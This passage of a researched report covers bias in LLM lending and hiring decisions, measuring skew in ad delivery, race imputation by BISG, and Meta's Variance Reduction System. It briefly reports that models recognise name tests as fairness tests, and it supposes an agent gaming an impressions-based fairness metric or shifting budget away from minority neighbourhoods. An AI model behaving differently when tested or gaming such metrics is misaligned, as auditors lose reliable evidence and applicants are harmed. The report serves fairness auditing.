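| Name | 1.3 points | 0.10 points |
| City | 0.3 points (not significant) | 0.06 points |

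The effect on approvals almost disappeared when the only clue to race was a city, though the difference in rates remained significant. A city is a crude clue, since most cities contain people of every race.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 applications from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They made a second version of each, moving the applicant to a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. Four small open models then decided whether to approve each version.

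Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% of the same applications when they came from white ones. The fourth model, from Mistral, made nearly equal decisions, but when it denied both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood one, which could leave the applicant with more to fix before reapplying.

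The prompt stated the minority share of each neighbourhood's population as a percentage, so the study does not show whether the models could work out a neighbourhood's racial make-up from a postal code. It also used only applications that real lenders had denied, and models far smaller than the ones a large lender could buy.

The two mortgage studies found different effects from instructing models to avoid bias. When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the rate gap fell by 60%, to 0.14 points. Agarwal and colleagues tried three instructions, including one to ignore neighbourhood demographics, but none reduced the gaps consistently, and some made them worse. Small models may follow such instructions less reliably. Realistic detail in the prompts may also weaken the instructions. In tests on hiring, Karvonen and Marks found that anti-bias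 prompts worked in bare test cases but stopped working once the researchers added such detail.

### Changing only the name

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about a named person in situations such as negotiating to buy a car. Across 42 versions of the prompt, the advice was worse for names common among racial minorities and women, and worst for those common among Black women. Adding a relevant number to the prompt, such as the car's usual price, could remove the gap. Adding descriptive detail had mixed effects and sometimes widened the gap.

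Newer models do much better on these tests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated, approved or ranked job applicants, borrowers and patients who were identical except for their names. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the margin of error rules out a gap much larger than 0.5. The results for ranking borrowers are less conclusive, because the test could have missed a small penalty.

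Applicants listed first ranked slightly higher, an effect about as large as any group difference the researchers measured. If a lender's software sorted its leads by postal code before a model ranked them, this could favour one neighbourhood over another even if the model ignored names.

Models can also tell when someone is testing them. When asked what an obvious name test was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised some tests by mixing applicants of different quality. This cut the figure to 2%, and they still found no significant difference.

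*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these experiments to describe its subjects as agents. It collected 7,909 decisions from four models in hiring, lending and medical triage. The clearest effect was in hiring, where applicants with names typical of white men scored lowest, by a small margin. But each "agent" made only one decision, and none carried out an action or saw what happened next, so the experiment could not show whether a bias grows over many rounds.

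Morla and colleagues also found an error in their own earlier draft that could affect other tests. They had compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same prompt, and had mistaken the extra spread for discrimination. Six groups' scores will spread more than two runs' scores even if the model treats everyone equally, just as the highest and lowest of six dice differ by about 4 on average, while two dice differ by about 2.

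Some bias persists in simpler tasks. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) collected 300,000 answers from six models asked to choose between first names to complete a sentence. The models' choices depended on a name's popularity and on the sex, age and race associated with it. Sex had the largest effect and race the smallest. Completing a sentence is very different from deciding who gets a loan, so these results are weak evidence about how models make such decisions.

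### What a name test can miss

An agent that ranks leads or writes emails may well see customers' names, but one that manages a campaign usually sees costs, locations and behaviour. In *HOBA* (2026), a system for bidding on ads, a language model reviews the campaign every hour, using figures such as the budget spent, the cost per result and the strength of competition. The model then sets limits for the software that makes the bids.

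An agent given only such figures would pass any name test, because changing a name would not change its input. It could still move money away from Black neighbourhoods if applications from them cost more. The agent in the earlier card and loan example would also pass a name test.

Even when an agent sees personal details, testing its response to one demographic signal may not predict its response to another. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Seghal and colleagues (2026) compared several signals of the same group over 14.8 million prompts. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), the signals' effects on the models' answers only partly overlapped, so the size and direction of the apparent bias depended on which signal the researchers used.

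The same paper cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone. A sales agent on WhatsApp reads every message a customer types, so it could respond to dialect even if the lender had removed the customer's name.

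## How can skew be detected in a running campaign?

Meta reports how many people of each age group and sex saw the Cleveland lender's ad, but not how many of each race. To detect skew, the lender has to compare those counts with what even-handed delivery would have produced, and deciding what it would have produced is the hard part.

### Delivery ratio, eligible ratio and variance

The most developed measures come from Meta's 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, which Imana and colleagues set out. The delivery ratio describes who saw the ad:

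> delivery ratio of a group = impressions of this ad shown to the group ÷ all impressions of this ad

The eligible ratio describes who could have seen the ad. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days.

> eligible ratio of a group = impressions of all ads shown to the group's eligible members in 30 days ÷ impressions of all ads shown to the whole eligible audience in 30 days

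Variance is the distance between the two:

> variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If 40% of an ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women, and the eligible ratios are 50% each, the variance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10. One impression in ten would have to move from women to men to match the eligible ratios. The formula halves the sum because each impression moved reduces both gaps. For race, the settlement uses four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other.

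An advertiser that tracks only variance can't tell which group is missing the ad, because delivery of 60% to men and 40% to women also gives 0.10. Chance alone pushes variance up, because it can't fall below zero. With two groups and 300 impressions, an unbiased system would still produce a variance of about 0.02 on average.

Meta also doesn't give advertisers the eligible ratio, so Imana and colleagues had to estimate it from the average delivery of ads that Meta's correction system had adjusted. A lender could instead run a neutral ad to the same audience at the same time and use its delivery as the baseline, as in a paired-ad audit, but this comparison would miss any skew common to both ads.

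### Compared with whom?

The eligible ratio is only one possible baseline. In this invented example, 25% of the people who saw a mortgage ad are Black:

| Baseline | Black share of baseline | Verdict on the ad |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible users of the platform | 32% | 7 points too few |
| Adults in the area | 24% | About right |
| People who meet the lender's income and credit rules | 15% | 10 points too many |

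The platform baseline is the best one for judging the delivery system, because it covers the people the system could choose from. But it ignores everyone who doesn't use the platform, and Meta's version gives heavy users more weight. If a platform has equal numbers of men and women, but each woman sees 300 ads a month and each man sees 200, women's eligible ratio is 60%. An ad that every user saw once would have an audience that was 50% women, and so a variance of 0.10.

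The local population is a suitable baseline for an advertiser with a duty to the public. The state agency that worked with Corpus and Koenecke wanted the audience for its ads to match the state's population, which it assumed was half men and half women. An advertiser can also ask the community what split it would prefer.

A baseline of people who qualify for a loan reflects whatever shaped people's incomes and credit records, including past discrimination, even though it sounds like the most relevant baseline for a loan ad. Using it also means accepting the lender's own rules without question.

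Even a baseline that the advertiser builds itself can shift. Imana and colleagues uploaded lists that were half Black and half white, and Meta matched the names to accounts. They estimated that the matched audience was 43% Black and 57% white. An ad whose audience was 43% Black would show no skew relative to the matched accounts, but its Black share would be 7 percentage points too low relative to the list. Since an advertiser can nearly always find a flattering baseline afterwards, it should choose one before the campaign starts and also report results against the others.

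### Impressions and people

Suppose a loan ad reaches 100 men once each and one woman 100 times. Men and women each receive 100 impressions, so the variance against an even baseline is zero, even though only one woman has seen the ad. Imana and colleagues use this case to argue that regulators should measure reach instead of impressions.

The choice between measuring impressions and measuring reach matters more when software is optimizing for the metric. An agent told to keep the variance in impressions below 0.05 could comply by repeatedly showing the ad to the few women who are cheapest to reach. Telling it to balance reach instead would prevent this.

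### How much data is enough?

Suppose 57% of an ad's impressions go to men and the baseline is 50%. The standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is:

> standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ number of impressions)

With 1,500 impressions, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so the 7-point gap is about 5.4 standard errors, far more than chance would plausibly produce. With 300 impressions, the fewest at which the settlement's targets apply, the standard error is 2.9 points and the gap is only 2.4 standard errors, not much above the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

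Both calculations assume that impressions are independent. If the 1,500 impressions went to 500 people, three times each, the platform made something closer to 500 choices, and the gap is 3.1 standard errors. If the 300 impressions went to 100 people, the gap is 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily explain.

Delivery can also look fair because there is too little data to detect a skew. Corpus and Koenecke treat delivery as equal if the 99% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, includes 50%. In a six-week test of a correction, men's share of spending was 53.2%, with an interval from 49.5% to 56.8%. That counts as equal, but the interval also includes 56.3%, men's share of spending before the correction.

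In large campaigns, it is possible to detect skews that few people would worry about. Men received 48.6% of impressions in the agency's campaign for conversions, with an interval from 48.0% to 49.1%. The interval excludes 50%, even though the gap is only 1.4 points.

A better rule is to set a tolerable gap in advance, say 5 points either way, and call delivery balanced only if the whole confidence interval falls within that range. An even split over 1,500 impressions would pass, since its 95% interval is roughly 47.5% to 52.5%, but an even split over 300 would fail because its interval is roughly 44% to 56%.

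### Where the labels come from

All these sums need a label for each viewer, and the advertiser rarely knows how the label got there.

| Source | What it offers | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Sex of viewers on Meta; whatever applicants state on a form | Blank or false answers; no forms from people who never applied |
| Voter files | Self-reported race in a few states | Registered voters only; some don't match an account |
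| BISG | Estimated race for anyone with a known surname and address | Errors that vary with neighbourhood, income and sex |
| Platform labels | Age and sex on Google | Partly guessed from browsing; accuracy unpublished |

Outside tests of the accuracy of platform labels have produced conflicting results, according to Corpus and Koenecke. They also cite research in which data brokers' demographic labels were less accurate than a coin flip, so buying labels may be no better.

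Race is the hardest trait for our lender to check. The auditors' method of inferring race from location won't work for this campaign because Cleveland lies in a single television market. The lender can estimate race only after people leave a name and address, which happens after the auction has determined who sees the ad. To check for racial skew in who saw the ad, the lender would have to run a separate paired test with lists drawn from several markets.

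### Guessing race from a name and an address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) combines two sets of census figures. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) gives the rule:

> chance of a race, given surname and place ∝ share of that race with the surname × share of the place's residents who are that race

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the last step is to scale the results until they add up to 100%.

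In an invented example, 4 in 10,000 Black people and 1 in 10,000 white people have a certain surname. In a neighbourhood that is 60% Black and 40% white, multiplying each rate by that group's share of residents gives 2.4 and 0.4 per 10,000, so a resident with that surname has an 86% chance of being Black (2.4 out of 2.8). In a neighbourhood that is 10% Black and 90% white, the results are 0.4 and 0.9, and the chance falls to 31%. Meta labels people using a 50% threshold, so it would label the first resident Black and the second white.

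A Black family that moves to a mostly white suburb may therefore not be counted as Black. Research cited in *STRATA* (2025) finds that BISG often misclassifies minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white. They may be among a mortgage lender's most likely borrowers. BISG mislabels 15.1% of people in Florida's voter data, but this average doesn't show where the errors occur. *STRATA* also cites a study of small-business loans in which such errors biased the measured approval gaps by up to 43%.

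The method assumes that, within each race, surname is unrelated to where people live. Marriage causes another problem, because a surname that a woman takes from her husband is evidence of his race instead of hers. According to *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026), the bias should be worst in groups whose women most often marry men of another race and take their names. A lender looking for a combined effect of race and sex could therefore miss it.

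More data won't solve these problems. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) finds that BISG's errors are probably mostly bias, meaning that they are consistently in one direction. A larger sample narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove this bias from the estimate.

A lender that has its leads' names and addresses can estimate the probability that each lead belongs to a given racial or ethnic group. Using those probabilities, rather than assigning each lead to the most likely group, avoids some of the error. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) gives the example of a person named Diaz in postal code 90403, who has an 81% chance of being Hispanic and a 13% chance of being white. The lender can count this person as 0.81 of a Hispanic lead and 0.13 of a white one.

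*ℓBISG* (2026) explains that this weighting assumes race makes no further difference to the outcome among people with the same surname and neighbourhood. An alternative, BIRDiE, assumes that surname makes no difference among people of the same race and neighbourhood. The better choice depends on what information the agent uses. BIRDiE's assumption is doubtful if the agent reads customers' names, while the weighting assumption is doubtful if the agent responds to dialect in their messages.

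### What wrong labels do to a gap

Suppose the true audience is 57% men and the labels are right 80% of the time for both sexes. The report will count 80% of the men as men, and 20% of the women too:

> 0.57 × 0.80 + 0.43 × 0.20 = 54.2%

The 7-point gap now looks like 4.2 points. In general:

> apparent gap = true gap × (accuracy for one group + accuracy for the other − 1)

At 1,500 impressions, the evidence of skew falls from 5.4 standard errors to 3.3. At 300, it falls from 2.4 to 1.5, so the test no longer detects a real skew.

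Unequal accuracy can also make an even audience look skewed. If the labels are right for 90% of men and 70% of women, an audience that is half men and half women will look 60% male. Comparing two ads labelled in the same way removes this false skew, because both ads have it, but the measured gap between them will still be smaller than the true gap.

*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* shows how errors in inferred race affect an audit. When the researchers applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters with a 50% threshold, 47% of the people it labelled Black were white, and 14% of those it labelled white were Black. A list that an auditor believed was half Black and half white would actually be 33% Black and 67% white.

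The researchers then simulated two ads, one neutral and one that the platform steered away from Black users. With true labels, Black people made up 50% of one audience and 43% of the other, a skew with a Z-score of 4.07. With BISG labels, the gap shrank to 2 points and the Z-score fell to 1.39, below the study's threshold of 1.64, so an auditor would have missed the skew.

Raising the BISG threshold from 50% to 70% cut the share of white people among those labelled Black from 47% to 38%. But the higher threshold excludes people whose names are weak evidence of their race, so the auditor has to start with a longer list.

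The study also includes a correction that uses the known error rates to estimate the true counts from the labelled ones. In the example, it raises the score to 3.73. The corrected gap is useful, but the score should be treated with caution, because the correction magnifies chance differences along with real ones and the test doesn't allow for that. A rough calculation from the study's error rates suggests that, with no skew at all, a campaign of this size would fail the corrected test about one time in four instead of one in twenty. The researchers acknowledge that their method leaves out the variation in labelling errors, and they tested it only on simulated ads and two racial groups. If an auditor can get a bigger sample, that is better than correcting a small one.

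### People with no label

Google reports the sex of some users as "unknown", and Meta's variance formula leaves out people without a sex label. These people aren't a random sample. Corpus and Koenecke cite evidence that they are more likely to be poor, with less data about them online, or to be non-binary.

An advertiser can at least find out how much users of unknown sex matter. If a report lists 440 impressions for men, 360 for women and 200 for users of unknown sex, men's share of the impressions labelled by sex is 55%.

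| If the unknown users are | Men's share of all impressions |
|---|---|
| All women | 44% |
| Half men, half women | 54% |
| 58% men | 55.6% |
| All men | 64% |

Between the two extremes, the skew could favour either men or women, though neither extreme is likely. Corpus and Koenecke ran 1,000 simulations for each of several more plausible mixes, including one with 58% men, an outside estimate for Google's users. Most mixes gave a share close to that among labelled users, but a heavily male mix increased the skew towards men.

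### Checking the agent's part

The lender needs records to check its own agent for skew. Corpus and Koenecke's agency had hired a marketing firm that owned the campaign data and kept no documentation. The agency had to ask for figures piecemeal and could not check for skew itself. The agency has since written a data format to use with future contractors.

If an agent runs the campaign, the lender should log every change to the audience, message, offer and budget, along with the time, the figures available to the agent and the options it rejected. Suppose women's share of reach drops from 50% to 42% in a week, and the log shows that the agent dropped one version of the ad on the Monday. The lender can run that version again alongside the remaining one, with equal budgets, and compare the share of women each reaches. Without the log, the lender would have to guess which of dozens of changes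 caused the drop. It should also expect the figures to be unstable in the first days of a new campaign, while the platform is still learning.

**Stages and the whole path.** The lender should measure each stage, and then the path from start to finish. Here is an invented case with 10,000 eligible people in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the ad | 3,000 (30% of those eligible) | 2,000 (20%) |
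| Became a lead | 90 (3.0% of those who saw it) | 50 (2.5%) |
| Reached a loan officer | 60 (67% of leads) | 35 (70%) |

Over the whole path, members of group B were 58% as likely as members of group A to reach an officer. A team that checked only the call-routing software would miss this disparity, because that software slightly favoured B. The figures for each stage show where the gap arose, which in this case was mostly before anyone clicked.

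Besides testing the agent on invented leads, the lender can replay real ones with a proxy changed. For example, it could take 1,000 logged leads, swap each postal code for one in a neighbourhood with a different racial make-up, keep income and loan request the same, and ask the agent to rank the leads again. It also needs to replay the unaltered leads, because a language model may give different answers to the same input. If 3% of decisions change in the plain replay and 11% change after the swap, the postal code probably accounts for the other 8 points. The lender should then check which neighbourhoods the changes favoured.

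Swapping one field may miss a proxy that the agent can recover from other fields, such as area code and language setting. Copying all the non-financial details from a real customer in the other neighbourhood is safer.

**A random comparison group.** Leads with low scores may never reach a loan officer, so they produce no loans and the scores look correct. To test the scores, the lender can send a small share of leads, perhaps one in ten, to loan officers at random, regardless of the agent's scores. If the randomly chosen leads from a low-scoring neighbourhood become loans as often as those from other neighbourhoods, the low scores are wrong.

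The lender needs about 430 random calls to each neighbourhood to reliably tell a 10% success rate from a 5% one, so this takes time. To test offers, the lender should show the comparison group the cheaper product first, so that nobody gets a worse deal because of the test. To test the ads, it can run one campaign on fixed settings alongside the agent's. The lender can't randomize Meta's auction, but both campaigns go through it, so a lasting difference between them suggests that the agent's choices are responsible.

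An agent may change a campaign every hour, so the lender has to keep checking for skew, and repeated checks produce false alarms. If delivery is perfectly balanced, a test with a 5% false alarm rate, run on fresh data every week, has an 80% chance of at least one false alarm over 31 weeks. Corpus and Koenecke tracked their campaigns for that long with 99% intervals, which would lower the chance to 27%. To keep it near 5%, the lender would have to raise the weekly threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.2, and raise it further if it checks several groups.

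A threshold that high will miss a small, steady skew. With 1,500 impressions a week and a constant gap of 2 points, each week's result is about 1.5 standard errors from balance. After eight weeks, the combined result is 4.4 standard errors from balance. So the lender needs one alarm for sudden changes and another for the running total, and both should go off only when the gap is large enough to matter.

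### What people took from the ad

All these methods count who saw an ad. In *Beyond Distributive Justice*, Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues (2026) object that such counts ignore what the ad conveys. They argue that ads spread the ideas people use to make sense of their own situation. A group may miss an idea because its members rarely see the ad, or may be misled because they constantly see a version that is too narrow or sensational. The paper's example is advertising about ADHD that repeats broad lists of symptoms and may lead viewers to misdiagnose themselves.

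The objection is strongest when an agent writes a different message for each audience. Suppose equal numbers of Black and white people see a lender's ads, but the white audience reads "Compare our 30-year rates" and the Black audience reads "Bad credit? No problem". Reach is balanced and the variance is zero, but only the white audience has learned about an ordinary mortgage, while the ads have led the Black audience to think of themselves as credit risks.

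So far the case rests more on argument than on measurement. Quaresmini and colleagues draw on British surveys about AIDS advertising from 1986 and 1987, which predate online ads and can show only correlations, and on simulations whose key values they chose themselves. The simulations also give some support to counting exposures. When rules equalized exposure, the platform withheld useful ads from the disadvantaged group much less, and this reduced the value it was maximizing by at most about 2%.

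One proposed direct test is to show people ads that vary in wording and frequency, then ask them to explain the message in their own words and apply it to a situation. A lender could ask people recruited from each group what its ad offers, whether they think they would qualify and what they would do next. Surveying only the people who reach its application page would be cheaper, but would leave out anyone who misread the ad and scrolled past.

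## Do the known corrections work, and who pays for them?

Removing age, sex and similar traits from one of Facebook's targeting tools did little to reduce skew. Adjusting bids while an ad runs has worked better, but it costs the advertiser more and the ad reaches fewer people. Giving each group its own budget looks cheaper than adjusting bids, but platforms don't let American advertisers do this for housing, job and credit ads.

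### Removing protected traits

The first correction came from Facebook's March 2019 settlement. The settlement ended lawsuits and charges that fair-housing groups, a union and job seekers had filed since 2016, according to a joint statement published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2019). The National Fair Housing Alliance (2019), one of the groups that sued, counted five separate legal claims.

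Besides limiting what advertisers could target, Facebook agreed to set up a separate portal for housing, job and credit ads and to change how it built lookalike audiences for them. It would no longer consider age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school or zip code when it looked for people who resembled those on an advertiser's list. The ACLU's *Facebook Settles Civil Rights Cases by Making Sweeping Changes* also lists Facebook group membership among the exclusions. The new tool, which Facebook called Special Ad Audiences, still matched people by their online behaviour.

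Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether Facebook's new audience-building tool produced less skewed audiences than the old one. They uploaded lists of 10,000 New York voters with different proportions of men, had Facebook build an audience from each list with each tool, and ran the same ad for Google's search page to both audiences.

A list of women produced an audience that was 96.1% women with the old tool and 91.2% women with the new one. A list of men produced an audience that was more than 99% men with the old tool and more than 95% men with the new one. Age hardly changed either. A list of 18- to 24-year-olds produced an audience that averaged about 22 years old with both tools.

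Race was harder to measure because Facebook doesn't report it. The researchers made large lists of Black and white voters in North Carolina and used Facebook's planning tool to see how many people an ad could reach with and without each list. The difference showed roughly how much of each list Facebook had included in an audience.

| Seed list | Tool | Share of Black list included | Share of white list included |
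|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In these runs, the gap between Black and white voters was at least as large with the new tool as with the old. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 fresh lists of each race, the gap was slightly smaller with the new tool. They call the evidence on race suggestive because most people in the audiences were not on the voter lists, and their race is unknown.

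The researchers also tried the tool as an employer might. They generated more than 12 million possible Facebook staff email addresses, about 11,000 of which matched real accounts, and used them as the seed for a job ad. The ad's audience was 88% men, compared with 54% when the seed was a random set of Americans. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the first audience and 15% of the second. An ad with tips on building credit also went mostly to young men when it used the staff list.

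The skew survives because many weak clues can add up to a strong one. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women have a certain browsing habit. Guessing a person's sex from that habit alone would be right 60% of the time. With 25 such habits, unrelated to one another, guessing the sex that most of them point to would be right about 85% of the time, and with 101 habits about 98% of the time. Real habits overlap, so each adds less, but a large platform can draw on hundreds or thousands of them. The tool can reproduce the skew without guessing anyone's sex, by finding people who behave like those on the list.

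The change did not affect delivery either. When the researchers used the random seed, which should have been roughly balanced, the audience was 66% men for an ad for artificial intelligence jobs and 72% women for an ad for supermarket jobs.

As far as Sapiezynski and colleagues could tell, Facebook had removed the fields it promised to remove in the settlement. Three years later, in a settlement with the Justice Department, Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads.

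### Adjusting the bids

The Justice Department's settlement with Meta, announced on June 21, 2022, was the first to deal with delivery. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed. It also had until that December to build a system to reduce the skew in housing ads, and if the system wasn't good enough, the government would take the case to trial. Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

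VRS starts when an advertiser labels an ad as housing, employment or credit. Meta also looks for unlabelled ads in these categories and refuses to run them. Imana and colleagues describe what happens next:

1. As the ad runs, VRS counts the impressions that go to each group. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race by BISG, then adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy.
2. It compares these counts with the eligible ratios to get the variance.
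3. When another chance to show the ad comes up, a machine learning model decides whether to raise or lower the bid for that person.
4. VRS multiplies the bid accordingly, and the auction goes ahead as usual.

In the earlier example, the mortgage ad had a total value of 45 cents for the nurse, including 5 cents for quality, and the shoe ad had a total value of 60 cents. If too few women were seeing the mortgage ad, VRS might multiply its bid for her by 1.5. That would raise the ad's total value to 65 cents, and she would see it instead of the shoe ad.

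The model that makes this choice receives the latest variance and a list of numbers that summarizes the viewer, but not the viewer's race or sex. It has learned from past campaigns which adjustment tends to help. To raise bids for women, it presumably relies on the same kind of correlated data that kept Special Ad Audiences skewed, though in VRS that data helps reduce the skew.

The settlement doesn't require every ad to meet the target. It sets the share of housing ads that must do so in each four-month period:

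| Requirement | Ads with 300 or more impressions | Ads with 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of at most 10% | 90.2% of ads | 91.7% |
| Variance by sex of at most 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Variance by estimated race of at most 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Variance by estimated race of at most 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

The Justice Department and Meta agreed on these targets in January 2023 and chose a consulting firm, Guidehouse, to check the results. Meta pays Guidehouse and sends it summary figures, which the firm uses to recalculate the variance and the share of ads that pass. Guidehouse has no access to Meta's internal data, runs no ads of its own and receives no information about costs.

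### An outside test

Imana and colleagues were the first to test VRS independently. They ran each ad twice, once with a housing label, which turns VRS on, and once without a label. Running real housing ads without the label would have broken Meta's rules, so they used six other ads, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product.

Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, targeted a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters balanced by race and sex, and got about 1,500 impressions. The researchers ran each ad on three sets of voters to measure delivery by race and on three more to measure delivery by sex, which made 36 pairs.

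VRS clearly reduced variance by race. Variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs without VRS, but below 10% in all 18 pairs with it and below 5% in 15 of them. There was less to correct for sex, because variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without VRS.

These figures are somewhat circular, because the researchers' baseline was the average delivery of the ads that VRS had adjusted, and ads tend to fall close to their own average. On its own, the test shows that VRS made delivery more consistent, but not that it brought delivery close to the true baseline. On average, 42% of the delivery of VRS ads went to Black users and 45% to men. By a separate estimate, the accounts that Meta had matched to the researchers' lists were 43% Black and 45% male, so the true baseline is probably close to the one they used.

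With VRS on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. Advertisers get less for their money, and some people who would have seen an ad miss it. Meta presumably loses little, since it collects the same budget either way.

The two copies of each ad went to different voters to keep the copies from competing with each other. Other advertisers' bids may therefore have differed between the copies. This makes any single pair unreliable but is unlikely to explain a pattern across 36 pairs. An ordinary advertiser couldn't detect the extra cost, because Meta doesn't disclose how VRS changed its bids.

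### When equality helps nobody

Variance depends only on each group's share of impressions, so a platform can reduce it by levelling down, which means showing the ad less to the better-served group without showing it more to the other.

The lender in the earlier example pays $5 a click, and its predicted click rates are 2.4% in the first group and 2.0% in the second. The best rival ad in each auction is worth anywhere from 4 to 16 cents. The lender won 667 of 1,000 auctions in the first group and 500 of 1,000 in the second. A platform could equalize these numbers in several ways. The costs below assume that the winner of each auction pays the value of the best rival ad.

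| Correction | Impressions, first group | Impressions, second group | Total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 667 | 500 | 1,167 | $88 |
| Lower the bids for the first group | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | $70 |
| Raise the bids for the second group | 667 | 667 | 1,333 | $107 |
| Do some of each | 583 | 583 | 1,167 | $88 |

All three corrections bring the variance to zero, so all would satisfy the settlement. But the first takes 167 impressions from one group without giving the other any more.

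Baumann and colleagues tested fairness corrections in simulations of a simplified ad market. According to Imana and colleagues' summary, the corrections risked levelling down unless the simulation ruled out solutions that reduced total impressions. Neither the settlement nor VRS includes such a rule.

The outside test found some evidence of levelling down in practice. Without VRS, the hair-product ad leaned towards Black users and women. In four of six comparisons, three by race and three by sex, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers and the other did not gain a similar number. These results show that VRS can lower variance without helping the group that was missing out, though six small runs of one ad are too few to establish how common this is.

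The last row of the table suggests that equal delivery need not cost 12% more. Even if the skew arose because rivals bid 2 cents more for the second group, doing some of each would raise the lender's costs by only about 1%. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside Meta knows why VRS costs more. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta require VRS to deliver at least as many impressions as the uncorrected ad would get, or change how it sets prices so that Meta bears part of the cost.

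### Which ads and which people

The settlement covers only housing ads. Meta said it would also use VRS for job and credit ads, as ProPublica reported, but it has not published targets for them.

Imana and colleagues reran the hair-product ad with credit and employment labels to see whether VRS worked as well for those categories. Without VRS, the ad's audience was 60% to 65% Black. A housing label reduced that share to 43% or 44%, close to the estimated baseline of 42%. With a credit or employment label, it was still 55% to 60%, and the variance stayed above the 10% limit set for housing ads.

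The test ran one ad on three audiences, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But only the label changed, and the correction was strong where a court could enforce it and weak where Meta had volunteered it. The choice of label could matter a great deal for a home loan ad, which involves both housing and credit.

The housing targets also leave Meta room to choose which ads it corrects. An ad with a thousand impressions counts as much as one with a million, and up to 19% of the larger ads may exceed the 10% limit for race. Imana and colleagues examined nearly 33,000 American political ads from 2024, because Meta publishes data on their size. The largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. If housing ads follow the same pattern, Meta could meet its target while leaving almost four-fifths of impressions uncorrected. At the stricter 5% limit, which 39% of ads may exceed, it could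 leave 90.3% uncorrected.

There is no evidence that Meta exempts large ads in this way. Guidehouse could check by comparing the sizes of the ads that pass and fail. A future agreement could prevent it by setting separate targets for large and small advertisers.

VRS also does not cover most of the traits that the Fair Housing Act protects. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer based on the outside test, points out that VRS does not correct for disability, national origin or combinations of traits. Suppose 100 people see an ad: 40 Black men, 10 Black women, 10 white men and 40 white women. Half are Black and half are women, so if the baseline is also evenly split, the variance is zero for both race and sex, even though Black women are only a tenth of the audience. Ebadolahi also wants corrections to cover ads for education, insurance and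 health care, and to take account of which ads people say they want.

### After court oversight

The court's oversight of Meta was due to end on June 27, 2026. There appears to be no news coverage of what Meta did with VRS after that date. The Justice Department's web page on the case dates from January 2025, and the last Guidehouse report it lists is from October 2024. Corpus and Koenecke discuss VRS as a working system in a paper for a conference held that week, but they presumably finished it before June 27.

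It is therefore unclear whether VRS still adjusts housing ads, or how strictly. If oversight ended on schedule, the credit and job ads may be the best evidence of what Meta does when no court requires it to meet a target.

### A budget for each group

An advertiser can also split one campaign into several, each aimed at one group and given its own budget. The platform then has to spend each budget on the group it was set for, even if another group is cheaper to reach or more likely to click.

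Imana and colleagues compared such a budget split with VRS. They ran the same six ads but replaced the single $20 campaign with four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, the split reached more people in each group than VRS did, for the same total budget. Unlike VRS, the split is also easy to explain, and advertisers can see exactly how much they spent on each group.

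Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, however. Suppose an impression costs 8 cents in one group and 10 cents in the other. Spending $50 on each buys 625 impressions in the first group and 500 in the second, so the first still gets 56% of the total. To equalize impressions, the advertiser has to divide the money in proportion to the prices:

> a group's share of the budget ∝ its desired share of impressions × its cost per impression

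Here that means $44.44 for the first group and $55.56 for the second, which buys about 556 impressions in each.

Corpus and Koenecke tried to even out the delivery of a state agency's Google ads between men and women. The agency also wanted to keep reaching people whose sex Google hadn't inferred, and splitting the ads between men and women would have left them out. Advertisers can't target these "unknown" users alone on Google, but they can target them together with men or with women.

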